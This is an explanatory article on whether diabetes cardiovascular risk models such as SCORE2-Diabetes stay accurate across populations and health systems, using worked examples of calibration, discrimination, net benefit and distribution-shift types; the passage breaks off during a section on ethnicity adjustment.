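# Robustness of diabetes-related cardiovascular risk models across patient populations and health systems

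## What does a cardiovascular risk model for people with diabetes predict, and how is it judged?

A cardiovascular risk model is a formula that uses facts from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, to estimate the probability of a heart attack, a stroke or a death from cardiovascular disease within a fixed number of years. It is one kind of clinical prediction model. Researchers build it on the records of one group of patients, the development population, and clinicians then use it on another, the target population. A model is robust to the extent that its predictions stay accurate in the target population.

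In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin and doesn't make enough to compensate, so glucose builds up in the blood. Clinicians track the condition with HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. Diabetes can also damage the kidneys. Kidney function is usually measured by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which uses blood creatinine to estimate how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute. In a myocardial infarction, or heart attack, heart muscle dies because a blockage cuts off its blood supply. In high-income countries, people with diabetes have on average about twice the cardiovascular risk of people without it.

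Clinicians estimate a patient's risk before choosing treatment because the benefit of a preventive drug depends on that risk. A drug that prevents a quarter of events would prevent ten among 100 patients with a 40% risk and two among 100 patients with an 8% risk, with similar costs and side effects in both groups. In its 2023 diabetes guidelines, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) tells clinicians to look first for existing cardiovascular disease and severe organ damage. For patients with type 2 diabetes who have neither, it recommends the SCORE2-Diabetes risk score.

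### From predictors to a risk

*SCORE2-Diabetes* (Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues, 2023) has separate formulas for men and women. The predictors are age, smoking, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and three related to diabetes (age at diagnosis, HbA1c and eGFR). The outcome is a first non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke or cardiovascular death within 10 years. It excludes heart failure and narrowed leg arteries. Including them made the 10-year risk about 1.15 times higher, so a predicted risk is hard to interpret without the definition of the event.

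The development data covered 229,460 people over 40 with type 2 diabetes and no previous cardiovascular disease, of whom 43,706 had a cardiovascular event. They came from a Scottish diabetes register, English general-practice records, the volunteer study UK Biobank and a group of older cohort studies. The Scottish register supplied 59% of the people and 79% of the events.

In one published example, a 60-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes lives in a European country of moderate cardiovascular risk. He does not smoke, his HbA1c is 50 mmol/mol and his eGFR is 90. His total cholesterol is 5.5 mmol/L, of which HDL makes up 1.3, and his systolic pressure is 140 mmHg. His estimated 10-year risk is 11%. The estimate is 17% for an otherwise identical man who has had diabetes since age 50 and has an HbA1c of 70 mmol/mol and an eGFR of 60.

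The formula behind these figures is a survival model, which describes how the proportion of people still free of an event falls over time. It starts from a reference patient and his baseline survival, the probability that he gets through ten years without an event. For men in SCORE2-Diabetes this is 0.9625, a risk of 3.75%. Each predictor has a hazard ratio, the factor by which the event rate changes as a patient departs from the reference. The ratios multiply, and the risk follows:

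risk = 1 − (baseline survival)^(product of the hazard ratios)

For the 60-year-old man, the published ratios give factors of 1.14 for blood pressure, 0.94 for cholesterol, 1.91 for having diabetes, 0.81 for the late diagnosis and 1.21 for HbA1c. Their product is about 2.0, so his risk before regional adjustment is 1 − 0.9625^2.0, or about 7.4%. Adjusting this to the region's event rates gives the published 11%.

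A yes/no classifier puts each patient into a class, such as "will have a heart attack" or "will not". Any risk model can be turned into a classifier by choosing a threshold, but this discards information. With a threshold of 10%, patients with predicted risks of 11% and 60% get the same label.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Judging whether a risk model works takes more than one measure. The standard measures are easiest to follow in a small example. In this invented one, a clinic has followed 40 patients for a full ten years. The model gave half of them a risk of 5% and the other half 20%.

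| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Expected events | Observed events | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 20 | 5% | 1 | 3 | 15% |
| Higher risk | 20 | 20% | 4 | 7 | 35% |
| All | 40 | 12.5% | 5 | 10 | 25% |

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have an event above those who do not. Pairing each of the 10 patients who had an event with each of the 30 who did not gives 300 pairs. The patient with the event had the higher predicted risk in 119 pairs, and the two predictions were equal in 142. The C-statistic is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with each tie counted as half, so here it is (119 + 71) / 300, or 0.63. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Machine-learning papers usually report the same quantity as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). SCORE2-Diabetes reached a C-statistic of 0.67 to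 0.73 in its own development datasets.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks agree with observed event rates. The simplest check is the O/E ratio, observed risk divided by expected risk. Here it is 10/5 = 2, so the model predicted half as many events as occurred.

Two finer measures use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. The calibration intercept, or calibration-in-the-large, is the constant that must be added to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the predicted total number of events match the observed total. Ideally it is 0. For the invented patients it is 0.91, and adding this multiplies everyone's odds by about 2.5.

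The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. *External validation of clinical prediction models* gives the usual equation for it:

log-odds of the outcome = γ + S × predicted log-odds

Here γ is a constant and S is the slope, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Between the two invented groups, the predicted log-odds rise by 1.56 but the observed log-odds rise by only 1.12, so the slope is 0.72. Changing the intercept alone cannot correct this, because adding 0.91 to everyone's log-odds gives predictions of 11.6% and 38.4%, when the observed risks are 15% and 35%.

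The name "calibration slope" is misleading because the slope alone doesn't show whether predicted risks are accurate. If a model underestimates every patient's odds by the same factor, its slope is exactly 1 even though every predicted risk is too low. The slope therefore has to be read together with the intercept or the O/E ratio. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) examined 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

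The C-statistic has a similar limitation, since it depends only on the order of the predictions. It would still be 0.63 if the model predicted the observed risks of 15% and 35% instead of 5% and 20%. If a model gave a risk of 3% to each of the ten patients who went on to have an event and 2% to each of the other thirty, its C-statistic would be a perfect 1, even though it predicted 0.9 events and ten occurred.

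van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, explain that different risk scores often rank people similarly because the relative effects of risk factors are similar across populations. The scores still assign different absolute risks because each one incorporates the average risk of the population in which it was developed.

### What a wrong risk does at a treatment threshold

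Suppose the clinic offers a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. The 20 patients with a predicted risk of 5% don't get the offer. Their actual risk was 15%, so under the clinic's rule they should all have been offered the drug, and three of them later had an event.

Used this way, the model is a classifier and can be judged by the usual measures for classifiers. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with an event who were flagged, is 7 out of 10. Its specificity, the share of patients without an event who were not flagged, is 17 out of 30. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had an event, is 7 out of 20. None of these measures accounts for how harmful a missed event is compared with an unnecessary prescription.

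Net benefit does. A clinic that treats from a risk of 10% upward accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who would otherwise have had an event, and the formula uses that exchange rate as its weight:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of flagged patients who had an event, FP is the number of flagged patients who did not, N is the total number of patients, and p is the threshold. For the invented clinic, the formula gives 7/40 − (13/40) × (1/9), or 0.139. This score is compared with those of the two policies that need no model. Treating nobody scores 0, and treating everybody scores 10/40 − (30/40) × (1/9), or 0.167.

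At this threshold, the clinic would therefore do better to treat everyone than to use the model. If the model predicted the correct risks of 15% and 35%, both groups would pass the threshold and the net benefit would rise to 0.167, even though the ranking of the patients would be the same. Overprediction causes the opposite harm by putting people on drugs whose expected benefit falls short of the clinic's own standard. The harm from a given error depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, predicting 5% for patients whose risk is 15% would not have changed anyone's treatment.

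### Patients who leave and patients who die of something else

The arithmetic so far assumed that every patient was followed for ten years, but real records are rarely that complete. In the English general-practice data behind SCORE2-Diabetes, median follow-up was 6.0 years. Patients change practice, or the study ends before their ten years are up. Statisticians call these patients censored if they had no event before their follow-up ended, and what happened to them afterwards is unknown. Counting them as event-free for the full ten years makes the observed risk too low, while dropping them makes it too high because the patients who had events stay in.

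The standard way to handle censoring is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Each time an event occurs, it calculates the proportion of patients still under observation who did not have the event, and it multiplies these proportions together. It assumes that patients who left observation had the same future risk as those who stayed. Censoring also complicates the C-statistic, because a pair of patients is usable only if the records show which of them had an event first.

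Death from another cause looks like censoring in the data but has to be handled differently. Among the 20 higher-risk patients in the earlier example, four might drop out of the records in the first month, before anyone has had an event, so that all seven events occur among the other 16. If the four moved to another town, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 7/16, or 44%, is reasonable, because they may have had heart attacks that the clinic never heard about. If the four died of cancer, they can never have a heart attack, and the proportion of the group who had an event is 7/20, or 35%. Such deaths are called competing events, and the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which allows for them, would give 35%.

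The choice of estimator can therefore make the same model look well or badly calibrated. *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease*, a validation study in another field, calculated the observed risk both ways for this reason. Deaths from non-cardiovascular causes are common in people with diabetes. The SCORE2-Diabetes development data included 28,226 of them, alongside 43,706 cardiovascular events. Pennells and colleagues estimated the hazard ratios with a Fine and Gray model, a type of survival model that allows for competing deaths. The problem grows with age. According to *Development and validation of the CARE-DM model to predict the cardiovascular risk* (2025), earlier models for people with diabetes either had not focused on older adults or had ignored competing deaths, so they predicted less well in older patients.

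### Which patients the test uses

A model nearly always performs better on the patients used to fit it than on new ones, because fitting picks up chance patterns along with real ones. Developers check for this overfitting by setting aside a random part of the data, often a fifth or a quarter, and testing the finished model on it. Testing on a held-out set is one form of internal validation. Others are cross-validation, which rotates the part left out, and bootstrapping, which refits the model on random resamples of the same data.

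Testing a model on a held-out set cannot show how well it predicts risk in a different population. The held-out patients attended the same clinics in the same years as the development patients, used the same laboratories and, most importantly, have the same average risk. A model can therefore have an O/E ratio of 1 in a held-out set from the country where it was developed and still predict half the true risk in another country.

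External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from another place, time or setting. *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* defines it more loosely, as a test on individuals whose data were not used to develop the model. Read literally, that might include a random held-out set. Only tests that meet the first, stricter definition help to assess robustness. Pennells and colleagues ran such a test of SCORE2-Diabetes on a further 217,036 people in Sweden, Spain, Malta and Croatia.

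Many developers do not go beyond internal validation. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found that 15 of 45 studies had tested their main model on a later period, at another centre or through independent investigators. Among those that did, one model's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60, while another's barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. The internal figures alone would not have shown which model's performance would drop. Only nine of the 45 studies reported an explicit calibration analysis.

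A model's calibration can worsen in new patients even when it ranks them by risk nearly as accurately as before. *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality* (2026) tested a model for patients with acute flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The calibration slope was 1.000 in internal validation and 0.883 in the external cohort, while the AUC fell only from 0.843 to 0.817. Refitting the intercept and slope to the external patients left the AUC at 0.817 because it did not change the order of their predicted risks.

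## What kinds of difference between populations are there, and what does each do to performance?

Two populations of people with diabetes can differ in which kinds of patients they contain, in how much risk the same kind of patient runs, or in both. Each difference has its own effect on calibration and discrimination. A model's C-statistic can fall in a new population even when the model predicts every patient's risk correctly, and it can rise even when every predicted risk is too low.

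### Two ways to split the same distribution

Let X stand for a patient's predictors and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for an event within ten years and Y = 0 for no event. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how common each combination of predictors and outcome is in a population. Distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between the development population and the target population. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

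P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

In the first line, P(X) is how common each patient profile is, and P(Y | X) is the risk for a given profile, which a risk model is built to estimate. In the second line, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X | Y) is the mix of profiles among patients who have an event and among those who don't. Three basic kinds of shift come from changing one factor while the other factor in the same line stays fixed.

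| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Machine-learning name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-mix shift | How common each profile is | The risk attached to each profile | Covariate shift |
| Risk-relationship shift | The risk attached to each profile | How common each profile is, in the pure case | Concept shift |
| Outcome-prevalence shift | How common the outcome is | The mix of profiles among patients with the outcome and among those without it | Label shift |

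*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth kind of difference, in which the outcome is as common as before but the distribution of predictors among patients with the same outcome, P(X | Y), changes. Its example is a hospital whose imaging equipment produces different images of the same disease.

### Three shifts in one example

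Suppose researchers develop a model on 1,600 patients, half with a 10-year risk of 10% and half with a risk of 30%, and the model predicts these risks exactly. The 800 lower-risk patients have 80 events and the 800 higher-risk patients have 240, so 320 patients have an event and 1,280 do not.

With only two predicted risks, the C-statistic is the average of the share of patients with an event who were in the higher-risk group and the share of patients without an event who were in the lower-risk group. (A pair of patients, one with an event and one without, is ranked correctly if both are in those groups, tied if only one is, and ranked wrongly if neither is.) Here the shares are 240/320, or 0.75, and 720/1,280, or 0.5625, so the C-statistic is 0.656.

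The researchers then take the unchanged model to three new populations, also of 1,600 patients each.

| Population | Share at higher risk | True risks | Events | O/E ratio | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 50% | 10% and 30% | 320 | 1 | 0.656 |
| (a) Case-mix shift | 80% | 10% and 30% | 416 | 1 | 0.583 |
| (b) Risk-relationship shift | 50% | 15% and 45% | 480 | 1.5 | 0.679 |
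| (c) Outcome-prevalence shift | 56% | 23% and 53% | 640 | 1.88 | 0.656 |

**Population (a)** has 1,280 higher-risk patients with 384 events and 320 lower-risk patients with 32. The model predicts 416 events and 416 occur, so calibration is still perfect. The higher-risk group now has 384 of the 416 events (0.923), and the lower-risk group has 288 of the 1,184 patients without events (0.243). These shares average 0.583, which is lower than in the development population only because the patients are more alike, so that 72% of the pairs are ties, compared with 47% before.

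The same thing happens in models with a continuous range of predicted risks. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with one predictor and tested it in patients whose values of that predictor varied three-quarters as much. The C-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88, even though the predictor's effect on the outcome was the same. In another simulation, they made the predictor vary one and a half times as much and weakened its effect by a third. The two changes cancelled out, and the C-statistic stayed at 0.92. It would have risen to about 0.96 if the predictor's effect had not weakened.

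Real validations can mislead in both of these ways. Nieboer and colleagues built a model of six-month mortality after traumatic brain injury and tested it on 14 other datasets. Its C-statistic was 0.71 in development and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in the tests. For each test, they also calculated what the C-statistic would have been if all the predicted risks had been correct. In one dataset the model scored 0.68, and correct predictions would have given 0.69, so the drop from development came almost entirely from a narrower range of patients. In another it scored 0.72, which looks like a successful test, but correct predictions would have given 0.77.

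**Population (b)** has the same mix of patients as the development population, but each patient's risk is 1.5 times as high. The model predicts 320 events, and 480 occur. The higher-risk group still accounts for 0.75 of the events, but the lower-risk group now accounts for 680/1,120, or 0.607, of the patients without an event, up from 0.5625. This raises the C-statistic to 0.679. If a validation study reported only the C-statistic, the model would appear to perform better in this population than in the development population.

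Risk-relationship shift doesn't always change the O/E ratio either. If the true risks became 15% and 25%, the two groups would have 120 and 200 events. The total would still be the expected 320, so the O/E ratio would be 1, but the C-statistic would fall to 0.578 and the calibration slope to 0.47. The model would underpredict risk for half of the patients and overpredict it for the other half.

Looking at the predictors can't reveal a pure risk-relationship shift, because their distribution hasn't changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports an extreme case in which researchers scrambled the outcome labels of ten datasets and left the predictors unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of them, while a monitor that used only the predictors performed within 0.03 of its no-shift baseline.

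**Population (c)** has twice as many events, 640, but the same mix of profiles among patients with an event and among those without one. Of the 640 patients with an event, 75% (480) are in the higher-risk group and 160 are in the lower-risk group. Of the 960 patients without an event, 56.25% (540) are in the lower-risk group and 420 are in the higher-risk group. The risk is therefore 23% in the lower-risk group (160 events among 700 patients) and 53% in the higher-risk group (480 among 900). The C-statistic stays at 0.656 because it is the average of the 75% and 56.25% shares, which have not changed.

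By Bayes' theorem, if prevalence changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed, every patient's odds of an event change by the same factor as the overall odds. When prevalence rises from 20% to 40%, the overall odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 8/3. Adding 0.98, the logarithm of 8/3, to every predicted log-odds would make the model exactly right again. In population (b), no single constant would correct the model, because the odds rose by a factor of 1.59 in the lower-risk group and 1.91 in the higher-risk group.

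### Real shifts rarely come alone

The overall event rate rose from 20% in all three populations, to 26%, 30% and 40% respectively. An analyst who knows only that events are more common in the target population cannot tell which shift is present or whether the model needs correction.

The three categories also overlap. In population (c), the share of patients with the higher-risk profile rose from 50% to 56% and the risk for each profile rose too, so both factors changed under the first way of splitting the distribution. Calling this an outcome-prevalence shift adds that P(X | Y) stayed fixed.

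In practice, the predictors and their relationship to the outcome may both change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) assume in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that real shifts combine the two. Butler and colleagues consider such combinations more common than not in healthcare, though they don't give a count. If the 80% share of higher-risk patients from (a) coincides with the raised risks from (b), the O/E ratio is 1.5 and the C-statistic is 0.601. The model's fault is that its predicted risks are too low, but someone who saw only the C-statistic's drop from 0.656 might blame its ranking of patients.

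Methods designed for one kind of shift can fail when another kind is present. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), existing methods assume either a specific shift or access to data from the place where the model will run, and neither assumption reflects how medical data really change. Butler and colleagues give a fictional example in which a sepsis model performs badly at a second hospital, and the investigators see that the predictors are distributed differently there. They reweight the development data to match, which is a standard remedy for case-mix shift. Reweighting doesn't help because the hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient and need calibrating.

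### Predicting from causes and predicting from symptoms

The arithmetic shows what each shift does, but not which shift to expect. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that this depends on whether a model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects. He starts from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process that turns a cause into its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. For instance, smoking should damage arteries in the same way in a town with few smokers as in a town with many. So when a model moves from one setting to another, he expects the distribution of the cause to change and the process to stay the same.

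Prognostic models usually predict a later effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. Because the predictors are the causes, P(X) changes between populations while P(Y | X) stays the same, as in population (a). The model therefore stays calibrated, but its discrimination changes.

Diagnosis usually runs the other way. A model that detects a current heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram infers a cause from its effects. A cardiac centre sees more heart attacks than a general practice does, but a heart attack should produce the same signs in both places. P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, as in population (c), so the model keeps its discrimination and loses its calibration. (van Amsterdam calls both situations a shift in case-mix, so for a diagnostic model his phrase means an outcome-prevalence shift.)

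The result arises because calibration depends on P(Y | X), whereas the C-statistic depends on P(X | Y). The C-statistic combines sensitivity and specificity over all possible thresholds, and both depend on P(X | Y) because each concerns only one outcome group.

van Amsterdam proves both halves. For prognosis, the proof needs three assumptions:

- The risk attached to each profile is the same in both populations.
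- Every profile in the target population also occurs in the development population.
- The model's predicted risk is exactly right for every profile in the development population.

The model's error is zero for every profile, so its average error is zero no matter how common each profile becomes. For diagnosis, the proof assumes that P(X | Y) is the same in both populations and that each population includes patients with and without the outcome.

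No model is exactly right for every profile, but small errors have a limited effect on calibration. Suppose the model in the example predicted risks of 12% and 28% when the true risks were 10% and 30%. In the development population, these errors would cancel and the O/E ratio would be 1. In population (a), where 80% of patients are higher-risk, the model would predict 397 events and 416 would occur, giving an O/E ratio of 1.05.

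### How well the causal account has been tested

van Amsterdam used a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models to test the theory. He found 1,170 external validations of 342 models with an AUC from both the original study and the validation. For each one, he calculated how much of the AUC above 0.5 the model had gained or lost. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74, for example, is a loss of 20%. If the theory is right, these changes should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, and their variance was in fact 8.2 times as large, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 15.1.

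This is weak evidence that prognostic models keep their calibration, which is the claim that matters most in cardiovascular prognosis. The registry had no numerical data on calibration, and variation in AUC can't show whether calibration held, because risk-relationship shift also changes the AUC. Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models, and the prognostic models may simply have been validated in more varied populations.

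Other evidence is mixed. Van Amsterdam cites experiments by Fehr and colleagues on models of cognitive impairment, in which models that used only causes of the impairment as predictors stayed calibrated when the distribution of those causes changed. He also notes that systematic reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which the theory rules out when every predictor is an effect of the disease. One likely reason is that many diagnostic models include predictors such as age, which is not an effect of the disease.

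Van Amsterdam argues from this theory that if both calibration and discrimination are stable across settings, the settings did not differ meaningfully and the test is weak evidence of robustness. Stability in only one of them would be stronger evidence. This is a useful warning about easy tests, but it doesn't always hold. If 30% of the patients in the worked example were at higher risk instead of 50%, the event rate would fall from 20% to 16%, but calibration would still be perfect and the C-statistic would still be exactly 0.656. He mentions in a footnote that such cases can be constructed.

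### The cause that the model leaves out

For cardiovascular prognosis, the assumption most likely to fail is that each patient profile carries the same risk everywhere. A profile contains only the variables the model uses, so patients who share one can still differ in other causes of disease. The profile's risk is an average over those patients, and that average can differ between populations.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a cause of heart attacks that the model doesn't include multiplies a patient's risk by five. In the lower-risk group, patients without this cause have a risk of 5% and patients with it have a risk of 25%. In the higher-risk group, the figures are 15% and 75%. In the development population, a quarter of each group has the extra cause, so the average risks are 10% and 30%, as before. In the target population, half of each group has it, so the averages are 15% and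 45%.

These are the risks in population (b). No biological process has changed, and two patients who match on every cause, including the missing one, have the same risk in both places. The only difference is that the missing cause is more common, which would be a harmless case-mix shift if the model included that cause. Because the model omits it, the difference is a risk-relationship shift with an O/E ratio of 1.5. With a weaker cause that only doubled the risk, the same increase from a quarter of patients to half would give an O/E ratio of 1.2.

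van Amsterdam lists this among the limits of his result, noting that a model may become miscalibrated when variables outside it also shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names unobserved prognostic factors, along with differences in care between centres, as a source of risk-relationship shift. A cardiovascular score with eight or so predictors leaves out a great deal, and its guarantee holds only if everything it leaves out is equally common among matching patients in the two populations.

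One of van Amsterdam's own examples shows how demanding that is. A model that predicts cardiovascular events over ten years from age and whether the patient has diabetes is developed in general practice and tested in a diabetes outpatient clinic. Doctors may well refer patients to such a clinic because their diabetes is hard to control or has already caused complications. A 60-year-old with diabetes at the clinic would then have a higher risk than one in general practice, but the model would give both the same prediction.

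A second difficulty is that some predictors in a cardiovascular score may be signs of disease as well as causes of it. A low eGFR, for example, may partly reflect existing damage to blood vessels that will also lead to a heart attack. van Amsterdam treats the simplest version of this, in which one hidden factor causes both the predictor and the outcome, as a third case. His example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, since smoking causes both. If smoking becomes more or less common, both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) change, so the theory doesn't guarantee that either calibration or discrimination will hold.

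### Which shift is more common in practice

Only data can show how often risk-relationship shift is the main problem. Most research on distribution shift has used images and text, where risk-relationship shift is less of a concern. A picture, for example, usually contains all the information needed to label it, so the right label is the same everywhere. Patient records are tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each recorded characteristic. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that shift in tabular data had received little attention.

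The most direct count comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained models on US census records and traffic data from one place or period and tested them on another. They then divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to the predictors and a part due to the relationship between predictors and outcome, using the method of Cai and colleagues. Among 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, the changed relationship accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2%. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.)

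The result depended on what separated the two populations. These are some of the individual cases:

| What the model predicts | Move | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share due to a changed relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance coverage | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
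| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Among the natural shifts, changes in the predictors were prominent only between time periods. Liu and colleagues created the last case in the table artificially by changing the balance of ages within one state. In five commonly used datasets, models trained on the largest demographic group also did nearly as well on the smallest group as models trained on the smallest group itself. Moving a model to another place usually changed the relationship between the predictors and the outcome, and the researchers conjecture that missing predictors are the reason. Two people with the same census record can have different prospects in California and Puerto Rico because the record doesn't include information about the local economy.

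Later work mostly agrees, but much of it isn't independent. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025) is an enlarged version of the same study. It covered eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations and again found risk-relationship shift to be the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 transfers of models between places, but these used only three census-based datasets, and the paper starts from the premise that risk-relationship shift is common. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared two prediction methods on nine datasets. Both were less accurate on the datasets with risk-relationship shift than on those with case-mix shift, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

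One reason to treat the percentages as approximate is that the relationship between predictors and outcome can be compared only for kinds of people who occur in both populations. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of risk-relationship shift is not well defined where the populations don't overlap. Lack of overlap can affect a large part of a dataset. In company sales records from the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found no overlap between the training and test data for six of seven features, because new products and customers had entered the system.

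The 87.2% figure should not be applied to cardiovascular models, because it describes only moves that caused a large loss of accuracy and concerns outcomes such as income, which depend heavily on where a person lives. The biology of heart disease is more uniform, and van Daalen and colleagues found that its risk factors have similar relative effects across populations. But the proposed explanation, missing predictors, applies to cardiovascular scores too. SCORE2-Diabetes ranked patients far from perfectly even in its own development data, so the model leaves out much of what separates patients who have events from those who don't.

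*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) is the largest of these studies to use clinical data. It followed over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and predicted 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes. For each outcome and year from 2015 to 2020, it compared a model trained on the previous year's data with one trained on the current year's, testing both on current patients. Its measure was slightly different from that of the other studies, because it counted a shift only if the newer model did significantly better. This criterion largely ignores harmless case-mix shift, since a new model can improve little on an old one that is still right about each patient profile.

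By this standard, 9.7% of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year showed a shift in the whole population, and 93.0% showed one in some subgroup. An algorithm had searched for the patients on whom the older model did worse, so the 93.0% means that an affected group nearly always exists but gives little indication of its size. The 9.7% is more reassuring, but it covers only a single year's change and outcomes within the next three months. A ten-year cardiovascular model has to remain accurate for much longer, and often in another country.

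## Why can the same risk factors mean a different risk elsewhere?

SCORE2-Diabetes puts one 60-year-old man's cardiovascular risk at 11% if he lives in a moderate-risk European country. With the same blood pressure, cholesterol, HbA1c and kidney function, his risk would be 8.4% in a low-risk country and 20.3% in a very-high-risk one. The ESC classifies 8.4% as moderate risk and 20.3% as very high risk.

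### Regional differences in incidence

Pennells and colleagues published these 10-year risks for four 60-year-old non-smokers with the same blood pressure and cholesterol:

| Patient | Low-risk region | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, newly diagnosed, HbA1c 50, eGFR 90 | 8.4% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Woman, same values | 6.1% | 7.6% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| Man, diagnosed at 50, HbA1c 70, eGFR 60 | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.0% | 31.2% |
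| Woman, same values | 9.8% | 12.7% | 20.4% | 34.0% |

The same risk factors can mean a different risk elsewhere because the rate of new cardiovascular events varies three- to fourfold across Europe. Pennells and colleagues grouped countries into four regions by their cardiovascular death rates. They reused the regional adjustments from SCORE2, the ESC's score for the general population, reasoning that these already reflected everyone in a region, including people with diabetes.

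That shortcut works only if diabetes multiplies risk by about the same factor in every region, and the evidence for this is poor. *Incidence of acute myocardial infarction in people with diabetes* (Narres, Kvitkina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 population-based studies. Among men with diabetes, annual heart attacks per 100,000 ranged from 206 to 1,630. Men with diabetes had between 1.33 and 4.17 times the rate of men without it, and for women the range was 1.55 to 14.37. Some of this spread arises because the studies defined heart attack and diabetes differently and some covered type 1 diabetes.

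*Beyond SCORE2* (2026), a review written for Romania, accepts that regional calibration is necessary but objects to applying a national rate to an individual. Romania is a very-high-risk country, so when a man moves there from a low-risk country, his score more than doubles, but the move itself doesn't raise his actual risk that much. Region is a proxy for causes of risk that the score doesn't include, and many of these don't change when he moves. The adjustment can therefore be right on average for a country but wrong for recent migrants or for people in a prosperous city in a poor region.

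### Causes the score leaves out

Komnianou, Kyriakoulis and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*, list some of the causes that common scores omit, including deprivation, a family history of early cardiovascular disease, autoimmune disease, lifestyle and how long a patient has had a risk factor. Of these, SCORE2-Diabetes accounts only for how long a patient has had diabetes, by including the age at which it began.

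According to van Daalen and colleagues, other scores such as QRISK3 in the UK, PREDICT in New Zealand and ASSIGN in Scotland also use deprivation and family history, and the first two use ethnicity as well. Leaving out deprivation measurably reduces accuracy. In a Dutch test, SCORE2-Diabetes, which omits it, underestimated risk for poorer patients and overestimated it for better-off ones.

People with familial hypercholesterolaemia have a genetic mutation that raises their cholesterol from birth. Komnianou and colleagues note that doctors should treat them as at least high-risk even if they have no other risk factor, and that SCORE2 is unsuitable for them. One such patient might take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and reach the same cholesterol level as an otherwise similar person who has never needed treatment. SCORE2 would give both the same risk because it doesn't account for whether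 a drug lowered the cholesterol.

### What ethnicity stands for

Ethnicity is the most disputed of the omitted predictors. In *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, Ching, Mohamad and colleagues (2026) describe ethnicity as identity based on shared culture and race as a social and political category. Neither defines a genetically uniform group. As predictors, they stand in for a mixture of factors that affect risk, including ancestry, diet, income, discrimination and access to care.

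The ESC's 2021 prevention guidelines suggest multiplying a patient's SCORE2 risk by a factor for ethnicity, taken from QRISK3. The factor is 1.7 for Pakistani patients, 1.3 for Indian and Bangladeshi patients, 1.1 for other Asian patients, 0.85 for Black Caribbean patients and 0.7 for Black African and Chinese patients. For the man with a risk of 11%, the adjusted risk would be 18.7% if he were Pakistani, which is above a treatment threshold of 10%, and 7.7% if he were Chinese, which is below it.

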